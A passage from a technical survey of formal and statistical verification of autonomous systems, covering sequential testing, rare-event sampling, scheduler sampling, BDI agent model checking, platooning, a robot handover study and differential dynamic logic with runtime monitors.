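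Suppose a delivery robot must succeed at least 95 per cent of the time. The engineer chooses a margin around the threshold, say from 94 to 96 per cent, within which either verdict is acceptable. The test then compares how well the two ends of the margin explain the results so far. If d of the first m runs succeeded, it calculates

(0.94^d × 0.06^(m−d)) / (0.96^d × 0.04^(m−d))

Each success multiplies this ratio by 0.94/0.96, or about 0.98, and each failure multiplies it by 0.06/0.04, or 1.5. If the engineer accepts a 5 per cent chance of either kind of wrong verdict, the test rejects the robot when the ratio reaches 19 and accepts it when the ratio falls to 1/19. The test would stop after 140 straight successes or eight straight failures. A robot that succeeds exactly 95 per cent of the time needs about 1,000 runs on average, and may get either verdict.

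Younes and Simmons printed the test's two verdicts the wrong way round, and Legay and Delahaye (2010) repeated the mistake in *Statistical Model Checking*. An implementation that follows the printed rules would accept the robot after eight failures in a row.

The 5 per cent limit doesn't apply inside the margin. A robot that succeeds 94.5 per cent of the time misses the requirement, but the test may pass it more than 5 per cent of the time. *Error control for probabilistic model checking* (Younes, 2006) proposed a method that limits the chance of error inside the margin as well, but sometimes gives no verdict.

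Both estimating and testing need a verdict on each run after a finite time, so "the robot eventually charges" usually has to become "the robot charges within an hour". This brings back the difficulty of choosing a time limit. Legay and Delahaye describe methods for properties without a time limit, but one of them is extremely slow.

### What a clean record shows

If a robot fails with probability p on each run, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. This is at least 5 per cent only if p is no more than about 3/n. After n runs without a failure, an engineer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. The same rule applies to a language model's sampled answers.

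After 10,000 clean runs, the failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000. A failure with a chance of 1 in 10,000 per run would not appear in 10,000 runs 37 per cent of the time, since 0.9999^10,000 is about 0.37. It takes about 30,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If a company has 1,000 robots with this chance of failure per trip, and each makes 100 trips a day, it can expect ten failures a day.

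The rule assumes that future runs will resemble the test runs. The Remote Agent's roughly 3,000 runs on Earth probably did not resemble its flight, because the timing was different. So even 30,000 more might not have revealed the deadlock.

### Making rare failures common

Two methods can estimate very small probabilities without millions of runs. One of them, importance sampling, makes the failure more likely in the simulation and then corrects the estimate for the change. Suppose a vehicle crashes if its brakes fail three times in a row, and each failure has a 1 in 100 chance. The chance of a crash is one in a million, so a million ordinary runs would contain one crash on average.

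If the simulator raises the chance of each brake failure to one half, one run in eight ends in a crash. Each crash is then weighted by the ratio of its true probability to its simulated one, which is (0.01/0.5)³, or 8 in a million. One eighth of 8 in a million is one in a million, the correct answer. With 10,000 runs, the estimate will typically be within about 3 per cent of it.

This works badly if the engineer has overlooked a more likely cause. Suppose the vehicle also crashes when its camera fails, which happens in one run in 100,000. The true chance of a crash is then about 11 in a million. The simulator has made only brake failures more common, so 10,000 runs have a 90 per cent chance of containing no camera failure. If they contain none, the estimate will still be close to one in a million, about one-eleventh of the true chance. The engineer cannot detect this error from the runs,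 because their results are consistent and the calculated margin of error stays small.

Splitting copies the runs that come closest to failing, without changing the probabilities. The simulator might start 10,000 runs, of which about 100 have a first brake failure. It makes 100 copies of each of those runs and continues every copy with new random numbers. About 100 of these 10,000 copies have a second failure. The simulator copies those in the same way, and about 100 of the new copies have a third. Multiplying the three fractions, each about 1/100, gives an estimated chance of failure of about one in a million from about 30,000 partial runs.

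The engineer has to choose the stages, and here too a poor choice can mislead. Stages that count brake failures don't make the camera failure more common, because it causes a crash without passing through any of them. Copies of the same run also share its early history. If only two of the original runs reached the first stage, 10,000 copies would contain only two ways of getting there, and anything unusual about those two runs would affect the whole estimate.

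In Formal Methods Europe's *FormaliSE 2020 keynote* (2020), Corina Pasareanu warned that statistical methods may underestimate the effect of unlikely inputs on a neural network. She proposed instead calculating the share of inputs that lead to a bad output, using constraints derived from the network, and tried this on a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. This method doesn't require guessing where the failures are, but it gives up the main advantage of sampling, which is not having to analyse the network.

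### Choices that the simulator makes

In most models of robots, some events have no assigned probability. For example, a model may allow a pedestrian to step into the road at any of 100 moments without specifying how likely each one is. Suppose a self-driving car always hits the pedestrian at one of these moments and never at the others. A simulator has to pick a moment to continue the run, and if it picks uniformly at random, it will estimate the chance of collision at about 1 per cent.

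A Markov decision process is a model that combines open choices with chance, and a scheduler is a rule that settles all the choices. An exact model checker calculates the highest probability of a collision over all schedulers, which here is 100 per cent. The 1 per cent figure would be right for a pedestrian who chose at random, but nothing in the model implies that pedestrians do. They might tend to step out just as the car slows down, which might be the dangerous moment.

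The result also depends on how the engineer writes the choice down. Suppose the pedestrian can either step out or wait at each moment, and the simulator chooses by tossing a fair coin. The chance that the pedestrian waits 49 times and then steps out at moment 50 is 1 in 2^50, or about 1 in 10^15. If moment 50 is the dangerous one, the simulator will almost certainly report that the car is safe. Both versions of the model allow the same behaviour, and an exact model checker would report 100 per cent for both.

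Legay and Delahaye gave a "big warning" that statistical model checking cannot verify models with open choices. Many tools accept such models anyway and make the choices uniformly at random without prompting the user. A user who doesn't know this may think the result depends only on the robot, when it depends partly on how the tool made those choices.

### Sampling schedulers as well

One approach is to sample schedulers too, and to estimate the probability of failure under each. A scheduler specifies a choice for every state, so storing one in full would take as much memory as exact checking. Lightweight strategy sampling avoids this by representing each scheduler as a single number. When a run reaches a state with k options, the simulator combines this number with a description of the state, hashes the result, divides the hash by k, and uses the remainder to pick an option. The same number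 always gives the same choice in the same state, so the simulator can repeat a scheduler for thousands of runs without storing its choices.

If the pedestrian chooses once among 100 moments to step out, about one scheduler in 100 selects the dangerous moment. Every run with that scheduler ends in a collision, so the tool reports a collision probability of 100 per cent for it. Sampling 300 schedulers gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one like it. But if the pedestrian decides at each moment whether to step out, only one scheduler in 2^50 makes the pedestrian step out at moment 50. Schedulers are usually identified by 32-bit numbers, which allow about 4.3 billion schedulers, and probably none of them would make the pedestrian step out at that moment.

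In *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) extended the method to problems with several goals, such as getting the most use out of a satellite without draining its battery. These problems have no single best scheduler, only a set of best trade-offs, in which improving one goal makes another worse. Their program samples schedulers, estimates how well each meets every goal, discards those that look worse on all of them, and spends the remaining runs on the rest. It then simulates the surviving schedulers with new runs, because a scheduler chosen for its good results may just have been lucky.

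They tested three versions of the program on 40 problems and compared the results with exact checking where they could. The table's last column gives the factor by which the trade-offs found would have to improve to match the best possible ones, so 1 is perfect. The ranges cover different versions and settings.

| Problem | States | Time for exact checking | Time for sampling | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
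| Deep-sea treasure, small | 2,400 | 0.4 seconds | 1.7 to 3.5 seconds | 1.02 to 1.34 |
| Deep-sea treasure, large | 26.1 million | No result in an hour | 2.5 to 28 seconds | 1.71 to 3.08 |
| Mars rover | 1.38 million | 1.3 minutes | 1.5 to 9.7 seconds | 15.4 to 43.9 |
| Breakable bottles, large | 40.6 million | No result in an hour | 9.8 to 28 seconds | 43.5 to 117 |

Sampling was fast on all four, but on the last two it missed the best trade-offs by a wide margin. Each experiment tried fewer than 10,000 schedulers, and good ones can be extremely rare.

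D'Argenio and colleagues prove, with a chosen level of confidence, that the trade-offs they find are achievable. They explain that they can't similarly guarantee that no better trade-off exists, because the program may have missed a better scheduler, and estimating how likely that is would be about as hard as solving the original problem. A safety check needs to find the most harmful scheduler. The danger is real if sampling finds a pedestrian who always gets hit. If it finds none, the 3/n rule limits only how common such schedulers are among those the program can sample, and a single one is enough to cause a collision.

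### Neural policies on a racetrack

When the agent makes all the open choices, its policy determines them and the difficulty disappears. In 2020 researchers introduced deep statistical model checking, which uses a neural network to make the choices in a Markov decision process and estimates probabilities from the resulting runs.

Simulating whole runs matters because a network can be nearly perfect by the usual measures and still be dangerous. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) gives an example from Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent crosses ice with holes in it. A network that copies an expert's move in every state but one has almost perfect accuracy, but it will do far worse than the expert if its route passes through that state and its move there leads into a hole.

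The researchers tested deep statistical model checking on Racetrack, a game in which a car must reach a goal line on a grid without hitting a wall. At each step the car can change its speed by at most one cell per step in each direction. As with the cart on the wet floor, the change can fail, and here it has a 20 per cent chance of leaving the speed as it was. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 neurons and learned by trial and error on three maps.

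The tool started the car at rest in each cell of each map and estimated its chance of crashing from there, to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence. On the smallest map, the chance was mostly below 10 per cent. On the other two, it was above 50 per cent over large areas, even though the researchers had used the best network from training for each map.

They also estimated the chance of reaching the goal, because a car can avoid crashing by never moving. Networks given a larger penalty for crashing during training did learn to stand still or drive in circles. On one map, training for 90,000 attempts instead of 70,000 slightly raised the average reward, the usual measure of progress, but in an area near the start the chance of reaching the goal fell below 25 per cent. On a ring-shaped map, a network that always started from the starting line found a route along the bottom early in training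 and never learned to drive along the top.

On moderately large maps, an exact model checker could calculate how well the best possible policy would do. When the researchers raised the chance of a failed speed change to 50 per cent, even the best policy could not always reach the goal, and the network did as well as that policy only near the goal line. This comparison separates the network's mistakes from bad luck that no policy could avoid, which sampling alone can't do.

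The number of runs needed per starting cell hardly grew with the size of the map, even on maps of almost 150 million states. It depended mostly on how good the network was. Networks that nearly always crashed or nearly always arrived needed few runs, while mediocre ones needed many. Checking every cell still took a lot of computation, and the whole study of larger maps used 158,377 hours of processor time.

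Racetrack has no traffic, and the network always has the car's exact position and speed. If a pedestrian could step out at any moment, the network would determine the car's choices but not the pedestrian's, and the tool would again need a scheduler.

### A robot that drops a block

*AS2FM* (Henkel, Lampacrescia and colleagues, 2025) applied statistical model checking to robots that run on ROS 2, a widely used software framework. The tool reads the robot's behaviour tree, a diagram of which action to try when, directly from the file the robot uses. Engineers describe the robot's other components and its surroundings by hand as state machines, and the tool translates everything into one model.

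The researchers tried the method on an assembly robot that has to move a block and, if the block falls from its gripper, start a recovery procedure in time. The model consisted of 14 state machines. The estimated probability that the robot behaved correctly was 0.499, with a maximum error of 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence. The recorded runs showed that the robot failed because its behaviour tree checked for a fall only before the move began, and so missed any fall during the move. After the researchers replaced one node of the tree with a version that keeps checking, the estimate rose to 1. Verification took less than a second.

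The 0.499 is a poor guide to how often the real robot would fail, because the researchers set the chance of a fall to 50 per cent. That setting did make the fault easy to find. If the block fell once in 1,000 moves, the correct probability for the faulty robot would be 0.999, and with an error of 0.01 the engineers could not have distinguished this from 1. Raising the chance of a fall is like importance sampling without correcting the estimate for the change, so it can be used to find a fault but not to measure how often it occurs.

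With an estimate of 1 and an error of 0.01, the repaired robot could still fail in up to one run in 100. Henkel and colleagues acknowledge that the method could miss rare cases. Their paper also doesn't explain how the tool chooses the order of events when several state machines can move at once. If the tool favours some orders, it could miss a deadlock like the Remote Agent's.

### From the simulator to a real drone

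Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, made statistical model checking part of training. They worked with a cart that balances a pole and with a quadrotor (a four-rotor drone). For each, they first trained a neural policy in a small region of states where they could prove a simple controller safe using standard control theory. They then simulated the policy from random starting states in that region. If a run broke a safety limit or fell short of the promised performance, they added it to the training examples and trained again. If the policy passed, they enlarged the region and repeated these steps.

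They required 99 per cent confidence that the chance of a failure was at most 1 per cent. By the formula for clean records, 459 runs without a failure are enough. This is a modest guarantee for a drone. If each flight had a 1 per cent chance of breaking a safety limit, there would be a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure in 100 flights.

Repeated testing weakens the guarantee further. Each check has up to a 1 per cent chance of passing a policy that is slightly too dangerous. If training produced 50 such policies in a row, the chance that at least one passed could reach about 40 per cent. D'Argenio and colleagues deal with a similar problem by dividing the permitted chance of error among all the schedulers they test, so that the total stays within the limit.

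The final regions were 6.14 times as large as the original ones for the cart and 224 times as large for the quadrotor. These factors appear to refer to volume, which would mean that each region became only about 57 per cent wider per dimension on average, since the cart's state has four dimensions and the quadrotor's has 12. The researchers' own policies passed the check within the larger regions. Four policies trained with more common methods broke the limits in 7 to 20 per cent of runs on the cart and 15 to 54 per cent on the quadrotor, although their rewards in training had levelled off at similar values.

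The researchers then tried the verified policies on real machines, with and without a powerful fan blowing at them. A policy trained with random noise in its observations and actions tracked the quadrotor's course most accurately. The simple controller failed on the quadrotor when the fan was on, although it was the only one with a mathematical proof. The proof used a simplified linear model without wind, whereas the policies had been trained in a more realistic simulator.

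Passing the statistical check did not guarantee success outside that simulator either. Curcio and colleagues used a second, more detailed simulator to test the quadrotor policies from the first stage of training, which had passed the check on the small region. Neither completed the course, and one crashed. The researchers conclude that the size of the verified region indicates whether a policy is ready for use. This may be true, but they compared only the first and last stages on two machines, and the later policies had also had more training.

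## 2003 to 2020: Verifying an agent's decisions and simplifying its world

Every check described so far depends on a model of the agent's surroundings. That model may be wrong, as it was for the quadrotor policies that passed in one simulator and failed in another. Researchers at the University of Liverpool and elsewhere therefore began to verify only what an agent decides given what it believes.

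### Programs with beliefs, goals and plans

They work with belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. A belief is an entry in the program's memory, such as "the way is clear", and it may be false. A desire is a long-term goal, and an intention is a goal that the agent is currently pursuing. The programmer also writes plans, each of which lists the steps to take for a goal under certain beliefs. A cart might have two:

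- If the goal is to reach the charger and the cart believes the way is clear, drive on.
- If the goal is to reach the charger and the cart believes the way is blocked, stop and wait.

Ordinary control software handles speed and steering. An abstraction layer between this software and the agent turns measurements into true-or-false beliefs. On a satellite, for example, the layer reads the fuel pressure and adds the belief "thruster x is broken" if the pressure drops.

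Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) explain in *Verifying Autonomous Systems* that this layer makes an exhaustive search possible. A robot can be in infinitely many positions, but its decision-making program usually receives only true-or-false beliefs about whether a measurement has crossed a threshold. Ten such beliefs have 1,024 possible combinations. The method needs explicit beliefs and plans, so it doesn't apply to a neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands.

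### Trying every combination of beliefs

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, describe the method and apply it to three kinds of agent. It works as follows:

1. Read the code of the abstraction layer and of any other agents, and list every belief and message that the agent could receive.
2. Replace everything outside the agent with a generator that picks a random selection from this list each time the agent acts.
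3. Run the agent's program in a model checker that follows every possible outcome of each random choice.
4. If a conclusion about the real world is needed, add assumptions about the world as separate logical statements.

The generator is an over-approximation of the world, because it can produce any sequence of inputs from the list. The model checker, AJPF, extends Java PathFinder, a tool that grew out of NASA's work on the Remote Agent. AJPF runs the agent's actual program instead of a hand-built model. A typical result is that the agent never chooses to go on if it believes the way is blocked.

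The fourth step matters for a robot that searches a grid of nine squares for a person buried under rubble. Dennis and colleagues used AJPF to prove that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has visited every square. To conclude that the robot will find the person, they had to assume that its sensors and motors work correctly and that the person doesn't move. A person who moves could crawl from an unsearched square into one the robot has already searched. They wanted such assumptions to appear in the theorem, where users can see them, rather than in a model's code.

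Their second application was a program for satellites that fly in formation. Each satellite has three thrusters with two fuel lines each, so the agent can switch lines if one breaks. The developers had already tested the program in simulation, using a "gremlin" that broke hardware at chosen moments, and on physical test satellites that they pushed off course. Dennis and colleagues still found situations for which the program had no plan. For example, the agent might learn of a broken thruster after it had already aborted the manoeuvre, or a repaired thruster might break again. They added the missing plans and checked properties such as these:

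| What the agent eventually believes | Faults allowed | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is holding its position | None | 33 | 10 seconds |
| It is holding its position, or a thruster is broken | Any thruster | 16,609 | 1 hour 19 minutes |
| It is holding its position | Thruster x only, always repairable | 2,890 | 7 minutes |
| The group has changed from a square to a line (lead agent) | None | 3,333 | 1 hour 5 minutes |

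These results also assume that the rest of the system works correctly, for example that the agent receives a route when it requests one. The proof that a satellite recovers from a fault covers only thruster x, because including the other two thrusters made the problem too large.

In the longest of these runs, AJPF examined about 3.5 states per second, far fewer than SPIN did when checking the Remote Agent. AJPF is slow because it runs the agent's program through an interpreter, which runs on a special Java virtual machine.

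### What a proof about beliefs leaves out

If a dirty sensor leads the cart to believe wrongly that the way is clear, the cart will drive into an obstacle without violating the property. When a belief is false, the proof guarantees only that the agent will act on it as its programmers intended.

The wording of the property also matters. In their third application, a car with adaptive cruise control, Dennis and colleagues proved that the agent accelerates only if it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front. This is better than proving that it never accelerates when it believes it is too close, because an agent with a dead sensor might have no belief either way and could still accelerate. But the researchers wanted to show that the agent follows a rule that Loos and colleagues had proved prevents collisions. Under that rule, a moving car that is too close must brake, whereas the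 property only forbids it to accelerate. A car that kept its speed and closed in on the one ahead would still satisfy the property. The agent's program contains a plan for braking, but the property doesn't cover it.

An agent can also update its beliefs too late. To keep the search small, Dennis and colleagues assumed that reasoning takes no time, so the agent's inputs change only when it acts. The search therefore leaves out runs in which a person steps into the corridor after the cart selects the plan to drive on but before it carries out the plan. The Remote Agent's deadlock arose in a similar interval.

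Excluding combinations of beliefs that seem impossible can save time, but it can also leave out cases that might occur. The search in the cruise control study included a driver who brakes and accelerates at once, and the researchers point out that a faulty sensor might report this. The satellite study excluded corrupted messages and messages from unknown agents, so its proofs don't cover either.

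Finally, an agent can cause harm that none of its beliefs describe. Suppose a property forbids the cart from driving on while it believes that a person is in the way. If the cart's program has no belief about people, the cart satisfies this property even when it hits someone.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster accept that their guarantees concern decisions rather than outcomes, but argue that decisions are the right thing to verify because nobody can model the world precisely enough to be certain what an action will do. They also argue that people judge one another this way, and consider someone's behaviour safe if that person used the available information and competently chose the safest option. If a robot hurts someone, they think it matters whether the robot knew of the danger and went ahead or had a false belief, in which case they call it "innocent". Dennis and colleagues add that certification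 may require a system to report, after an accident or near miss, what it knew and what it was trying to do.

This is a good argument for using the method to investigate accidents, because engineers need to know whether to repair the decision-making program or the sensors. It is less convincing as an argument about safety. A driver who changes lane without looking is still at fault even if they believed the lane was clear. Fisher, Dennis and Webster's proposed standard does require people to use the information they have, but the model checker takes the agent's beliefs as given, so it can't show that the abstraction layer made proper use of the available information in forming them.

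In *Verification for space robotics*, Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues recommend using several methods on each component, since formal verification usually works only on an abstraction while tests can run the real code. For a simple planetary rover with four components, they counted how many of three kinds of method could apply to each. The total was nine out of 12, which they converted to a confidence score of 75 per cent. That average hides a score of only one out of three for the vision system, on which the agent's beliefs depend.

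### Checking decisions and timing separately

In a vehicle platoon, a person drives the first vehicle and the others follow automatically. To join in the middle, a vehicle sends a request to the leader, which signals the vehicle behind the chosen spot to open a gap of about 17 metres. Once the leader sends approval, the driver of the joining vehicle changes lane. The vehicle then switches to automatic speed control and, when it is close enough to the one in front, automatic steering.

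AJPF can't handle timing and is too slow to check a whole platoon. Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, therefore split the problem in two. They used AJPF to check the program of a single follower, which took about 12 hours. This showed, for example, that a vehicle never starts to change lane unless it believes the leader has agreed. They then used Uppaal, a model checker for systems with clocks, on a hand-built model of a leader and three other vehicles. Uppaal took under three seconds to verify, for example, that the leader agrees only after the gap is open and that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds.

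The researchers also proved that the two sets of results hold together for the whole platoon. AJPF's model leaves out time limits on messages and movements. This only adds possible behaviour, so whatever AJPF proves about decisions still holds in the timed system. For the timing results, the researchers assumed that the agents' reasoning takes negligible time, so replacing an agent with a simple model of its inputs and outputs doesn't change the timing.

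This argument works only if no property combines time with belief. It can't prove, for example, that a vehicle will believe within five seconds that the leader has withdrawn permission. In an interview by Muehlhauser (2014), *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher gave an even harder example, in which a robot must be at least 80 per cent likely to notice a request and intend to answer it within 30 seconds. He said researchers had not yet studied such combinations of logics in much detail. He also wanted to keep the decision-making agent as small as possible, because verifying a very large one is probably infeasible.

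The most serious omission in the platooning study is the handling of late messages, because decisions and timing affect each other most during a delay. The platoon needs one procedure for staying safe during a delay it can recover from, and another for breaking up if it can't recover. The verified program contains neither, because adding them made the search so large that AJPF could not verify any property.

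The researchers also assumed in the Uppaal model that vehicles always adjust their gaps on time and that the leader handles one request at a time. They built this model by hand, so it could differ from the agent's program. To reduce this risk, they described the model's behaviour without its timing and checked that description against the program.

The model records whether a gap is open but not where the vehicles are, so in the model a car from outside the platoon can't drive into the gap. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) later added space. Each vehicle reserves the space it needs to operate safely and can claim space in another lane. If it decides that changing lanes is safe, it turns the claim into a reservation.

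### A robot that hands over a table leg

*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) compares model checking with simulation and experiments. The robot, BERT 2, has a humanoid upper body and helps a person assemble a table. It picks up a table leg and holds it out to the person. It should let go only when its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling.

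One requirement was that at least 95 per cent of handovers succeed. The model checker PRISM calculated a success rate of almost 100 per cent. But only 80 of 100 handovers succeeded in simulation, and 88 of 100 in experiments with ten volunteers. An engineer who relied only on PRISM would have approved a robot that missed the requirement.

The formal model did not allow the robot to drop the leg. The simulated robot dropped it in about 20 per cent of runs, which was too pessimistic, since the real robot dropped it in only three of 100 separate trials. The formal model also let the robot keep reading its sensors for up to 100 seconds, so a wrong reading hardly mattered. The researchers had measured how often a sensor spoiled a whole handover, so they changed the model to take one reading per sensor. They then added the other faults to the model.

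| Version of the formal model | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Guessed sensor error rates | 99.9995% |
| Measured sensor error rates | 99.9995% |
| Only one reading per sensor | 90.0% |
| Robot can drop the leg | 88.2% |
| Robot's motion planning can fail | 88.0% |

After similar adjustments, the simulation gave 87.8 per cent. Webster and colleagues think this agreement justifies greater confidence, but it is weak evidence because they had adjusted both models to match the same experiments. The final 88.0 per cent is the product of the success rates they entered for the two unreliable sensors (0.929 and 0.969), the grip (0.98) and the motion planning (0.998).

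The disagreements were more useful. In one of 500 simulated runs, but never in the experiments, the robot's control program crashed because the motion planner did not respond in time. The formal model also contained no speeds or distances, so the researchers could not use it to check three of the safety requirements. One of these required the robot to start at restricted speed, and the real robot failed to do so in 20 of 98 tests.

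None of the three methods properly tested whether the robot might let go before the person was ready. PRISM reported that this never happens, but in the model the person is always ready and the sensors never report readiness by mistake. The researchers had set the rate of such mistakes to zero because they saw none in their tests, but none could have occurred, since every volunteer was ready every time.

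The program that checked the simulation runs counted a person as ready only if the sensors reported it. It counted the person as not ready in 53 runs, and the robot passed them all, but in these runs the person was apparently ready and a sensor had failed to detect it. The simulation was therefore checking whether the robot acted on its beliefs, as AJPF does, although the requirement was about the person.

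### Plans made with abstract actions

Agents also use abstractions when they plan. An action such as "deliver the parcel" may stand for a long sequence of movements. Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2024), in *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories*, worked out when an agent can rely on a plan made with such actions. The situation calculus is a logic whose formulas define when each action is possible and what it changes. A situation is the history of all actions done so far.

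In their example, a shipment has to go from a warehouse to a café. The high-level description has two actions, taking a route and delivering. The low-level description has individual roads, road closures, weather, unloading and signatures. A mapping between them turns "take route C" into a program that drives to a place called L4 and then on to the destination, and "deliver" into unloading the shipment and getting a signature. It also translates facts, so a shipment has "priority" if it is an express shipment or the weather is bad.

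The abstraction is sound only if every plan that provably works at the high level has at least one low-level version that provably works too. If closed roads made route C impassable, for instance, and the high-level description still allowed it, the abstraction would be unsound. Soundness also requires the high-level description to allow every high-level action that the low level might be able to carry out.

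It is complete if the same conditions hold in the other direction. The example is sound but not complete. The low-level description records that this is an express shipment, which is not allowed to take route B, but the high-level description leaves open whether the shipment has priority. The high-level planner therefore treats route B as possible when it isn't. A plan that uses route C is still reliable, because that route is open to every shipment.

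This kind of soundness ensures that a plan has some successful low-level version, whereas merging states gives an over-approximation that covers every run. It also compares the two levels only at the end of each high-level action. The shipment is therefore never at L4 in the high-level description, even though it passes through L4 halfway along route C at the low level. If L4 were a school playground, a proof that the shipment never goes there would hold for the high-level description even though the truck would drive through the playground.

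*Towards Bridging the Gap Between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (Hofmann, 2023) gives examples from real robots. One robot has to calibrate its arm before using it. The arm swings around during calibration, so the robot must calibrate it before driving up to a table. If the calibration is hidden inside the action "pick up the cup", the planner can't schedule it earlier. Another robot's camera needs time to start, and can interfere with a machine's light barrier if it stays on.

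To fix these timing problems, Hofmann describes the hardware's requirements separately and transforms the high-level program to meet them. For unreliable sensors and motors, he maps each high-level action to a low-level program that handles the errors, and gives conditions under which the two levels are equivalent. The planner can then work without probabilities, as long as the error rates in the low-level description are correct.

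## 2013 to 2025: Proofs about continuous motion

The high-level delivery plan left out the playground because it recorded the truck's position only at the end of each action. A model that divides time into steps and space into cells can miss a collision in the same way. Proofs about continuous motion avoid this problem by covering every instant between decisions.

### What grids and time steps hide

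Suppose the cart in the corridor moves at speed 3, from cell 4 to cell 7 in one step, while a person stands in cell 5. The model never places the cart in cell 5, so a search for states in which the cart and the person share a cell finds nothing, although a real cart would hit the person. Two carts that meet head-on can also swap cells in one step, as two robots did in the model of the alpha algorithm.

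In a straight corridor, the verifier can fix this by checking every cell the cart crosses, from p to p + v, and by forbidding swaps. If a robot can take different paths between two steps, the verifier needs a safety margin instead. Suppose the model records positions every T seconds and nothing moves faster than V. Every moment is within T/2 seconds of a recorded one, so the cart is always within VT/2 of a recorded position. If all its recorded positions are more than VT/2 from a stationary person, it can't have touched the person between recordings. At 3 cells per step the margin is 1.5 cells, so the check reports a possible collision when the cart is in cell 4 and a person is in cell 5.

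If both objects move, they can approach each other at 2V, and the margin doubles to VT. Two carts with a top speed of 1 must then stay more than one cell apart, which rules out the swap. The verifier must also add the objects' sizes to the margin, because this calculation treats them as points.

A margin also causes false alarms, for example when a cart stops safely in cell 4. Halving the time step halves the margin, but a bounded search then needs twice as many steps to cover the same period.

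### A model with an equation of motion

A hybrid model describes the controller's decisions as a program and the movement between decisions as a differential equation, which gives the rate at which each quantity changes. The motion therefore does not have to be divided into time steps. Differential dynamic logic is a logic for proving properties of such models, and KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for it.

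Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, introduce the logic with a very simple car on a straight line. Its position p must stay above 0. The controller chooses the velocity v, which takes effect at once, and it makes a new choice at least every T seconds. The proof has three ingredients:

- **Allowed actions:** the controller may choose any v for which p + Tv > 0.
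- **Equation of motion:** p′ = v, for at most T seconds, where p′ is the rate at which p changes.
- **Invariant:** p > 0, a statement that is true at the start and that nothing in the model can make false.

The theorem is

T > 0 ∧ p > 0 → [(control; motion)*] p > 0

The arrow means "if … then", the star means "repeated any number of times", and the square brackets mean "after every possible run".

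The proof uses the car's position t seconds after the last decision, which is p + tv. If v is zero or positive, this is at least p. If v is negative, the position is lowest at t = T, and the controller may choose v only if that position, p + Tv, is above 0. So the position stays above 0 until the next decision, when the same argument applies again. In the model the motion may end at any moment up to T, so "after every possible run" includes every instant between decisions.

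The proof covers unlimited time, as with the predicate d > v(v − 1)/2 for the cart. It also covers every value of p and T. For instance, a car at 2 metres whose controller runs every half second may reverse at any speed below 4 metres per second.

Researchers call the set of allowed actions a control envelope. Proving the envelope safe is more useful than proving one controller safe, because the result covers every controller that stays inside it. But the condition on v discards every run that breaks it. If a badly written envelope allowed no action, the model would stop, and every safety property would hold because no run could violate it. The simple car avoids this problem because it can always choose v = 0. In a more complicated model, the verifier has to check that some action is always allowed, just as it has to check for deadlocks in merged states.

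### From a proof to a runtime monitor

A neural network may choose actions outside the envelope. A method called ModelPlex therefore turns the proved model into a runtime monitor. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, explain that most of the work happens before the car drives. The theorem prover takes the question "could the model make this step?" and reduces it to plain arithmetic, in which p is a value before the step and p⁺ the value after it. While the car drives, the monitor only has to insert measured values and check whether the formula is true. For the simple car, the formula for a decision is

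p⁺ = p ∧ p + Tv⁺ > 0 ∧ t⁺ = 0

The decision must not change the car's position, the new velocity must be an allowed one, and the clock that times the next decision must restart. If the car is at 2 metres, T is half a second and the network outputs a velocity of −5 metres per second, then p + Tv⁺ is −0.5, so the monitor rejects that velocity and substitutes a safe action, such as stopping.

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that ModelPlex can also generate a check on the car's motion, because the proof covers the real car only as far as the model fits it. If the car chose a velocity of −3 metres per second and has moved 0.9 metres after 0.2 seconds instead of 0.6, perhaps because it is rolling downhill, no run of the model matches the measurement. The monitor can then sound an alarm or brake, but the proof doesn't cover what happens next.

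This check finds a mismatch only after it has occurred, which may be too late, as it would be for the cart on the wet floor. The measurements can also be wrong. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extended the method to systems that the monitor can only partly observe. For example, if a position sensor may be off by half a metre, the monitor has to assume that the car is half a metre closer to 0 than the sensor indicates.

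### When an instruction to climb is safe

*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) applied differential dynamic logic to a system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing for airliners. ACAS X gives pilots vertical instructions, called advisories, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

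The designers of ACAS X modelled encounters between aircraft as a Markov decision process. From this they computed a table of scores for every advisory at each point on a large grid of positions and speeds. The scores weigh the risk of a near collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts. In flight, the system interpolates between neighbouring grid points and issues the advisory with the best score.

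The table was too large to verify directly, so Jeannin and colleagues first worked out, without using it, when each advisory is safe. Suppose two aircraft fly level towards each other at the same height, closing at 800 feet per second, and the system tells one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second). The weakest response the model allows is to accelerate upwards at a quarter of gravity, reach 25 feet per second after 3.1 seconds and then climb steadily. After t seconds the aircraft has gained 25t − 39 feet, so it is more than 100 feet above the other after about 5.55 seconds. By then the aircraft are 4,440 feet closer, and they must still be more than 500 feet apart horizontally. The advisory is therefore safe if the pilot reacts at once and the aircraft start more than about 4,940 feet apart. Climbing faster only increases the separation.

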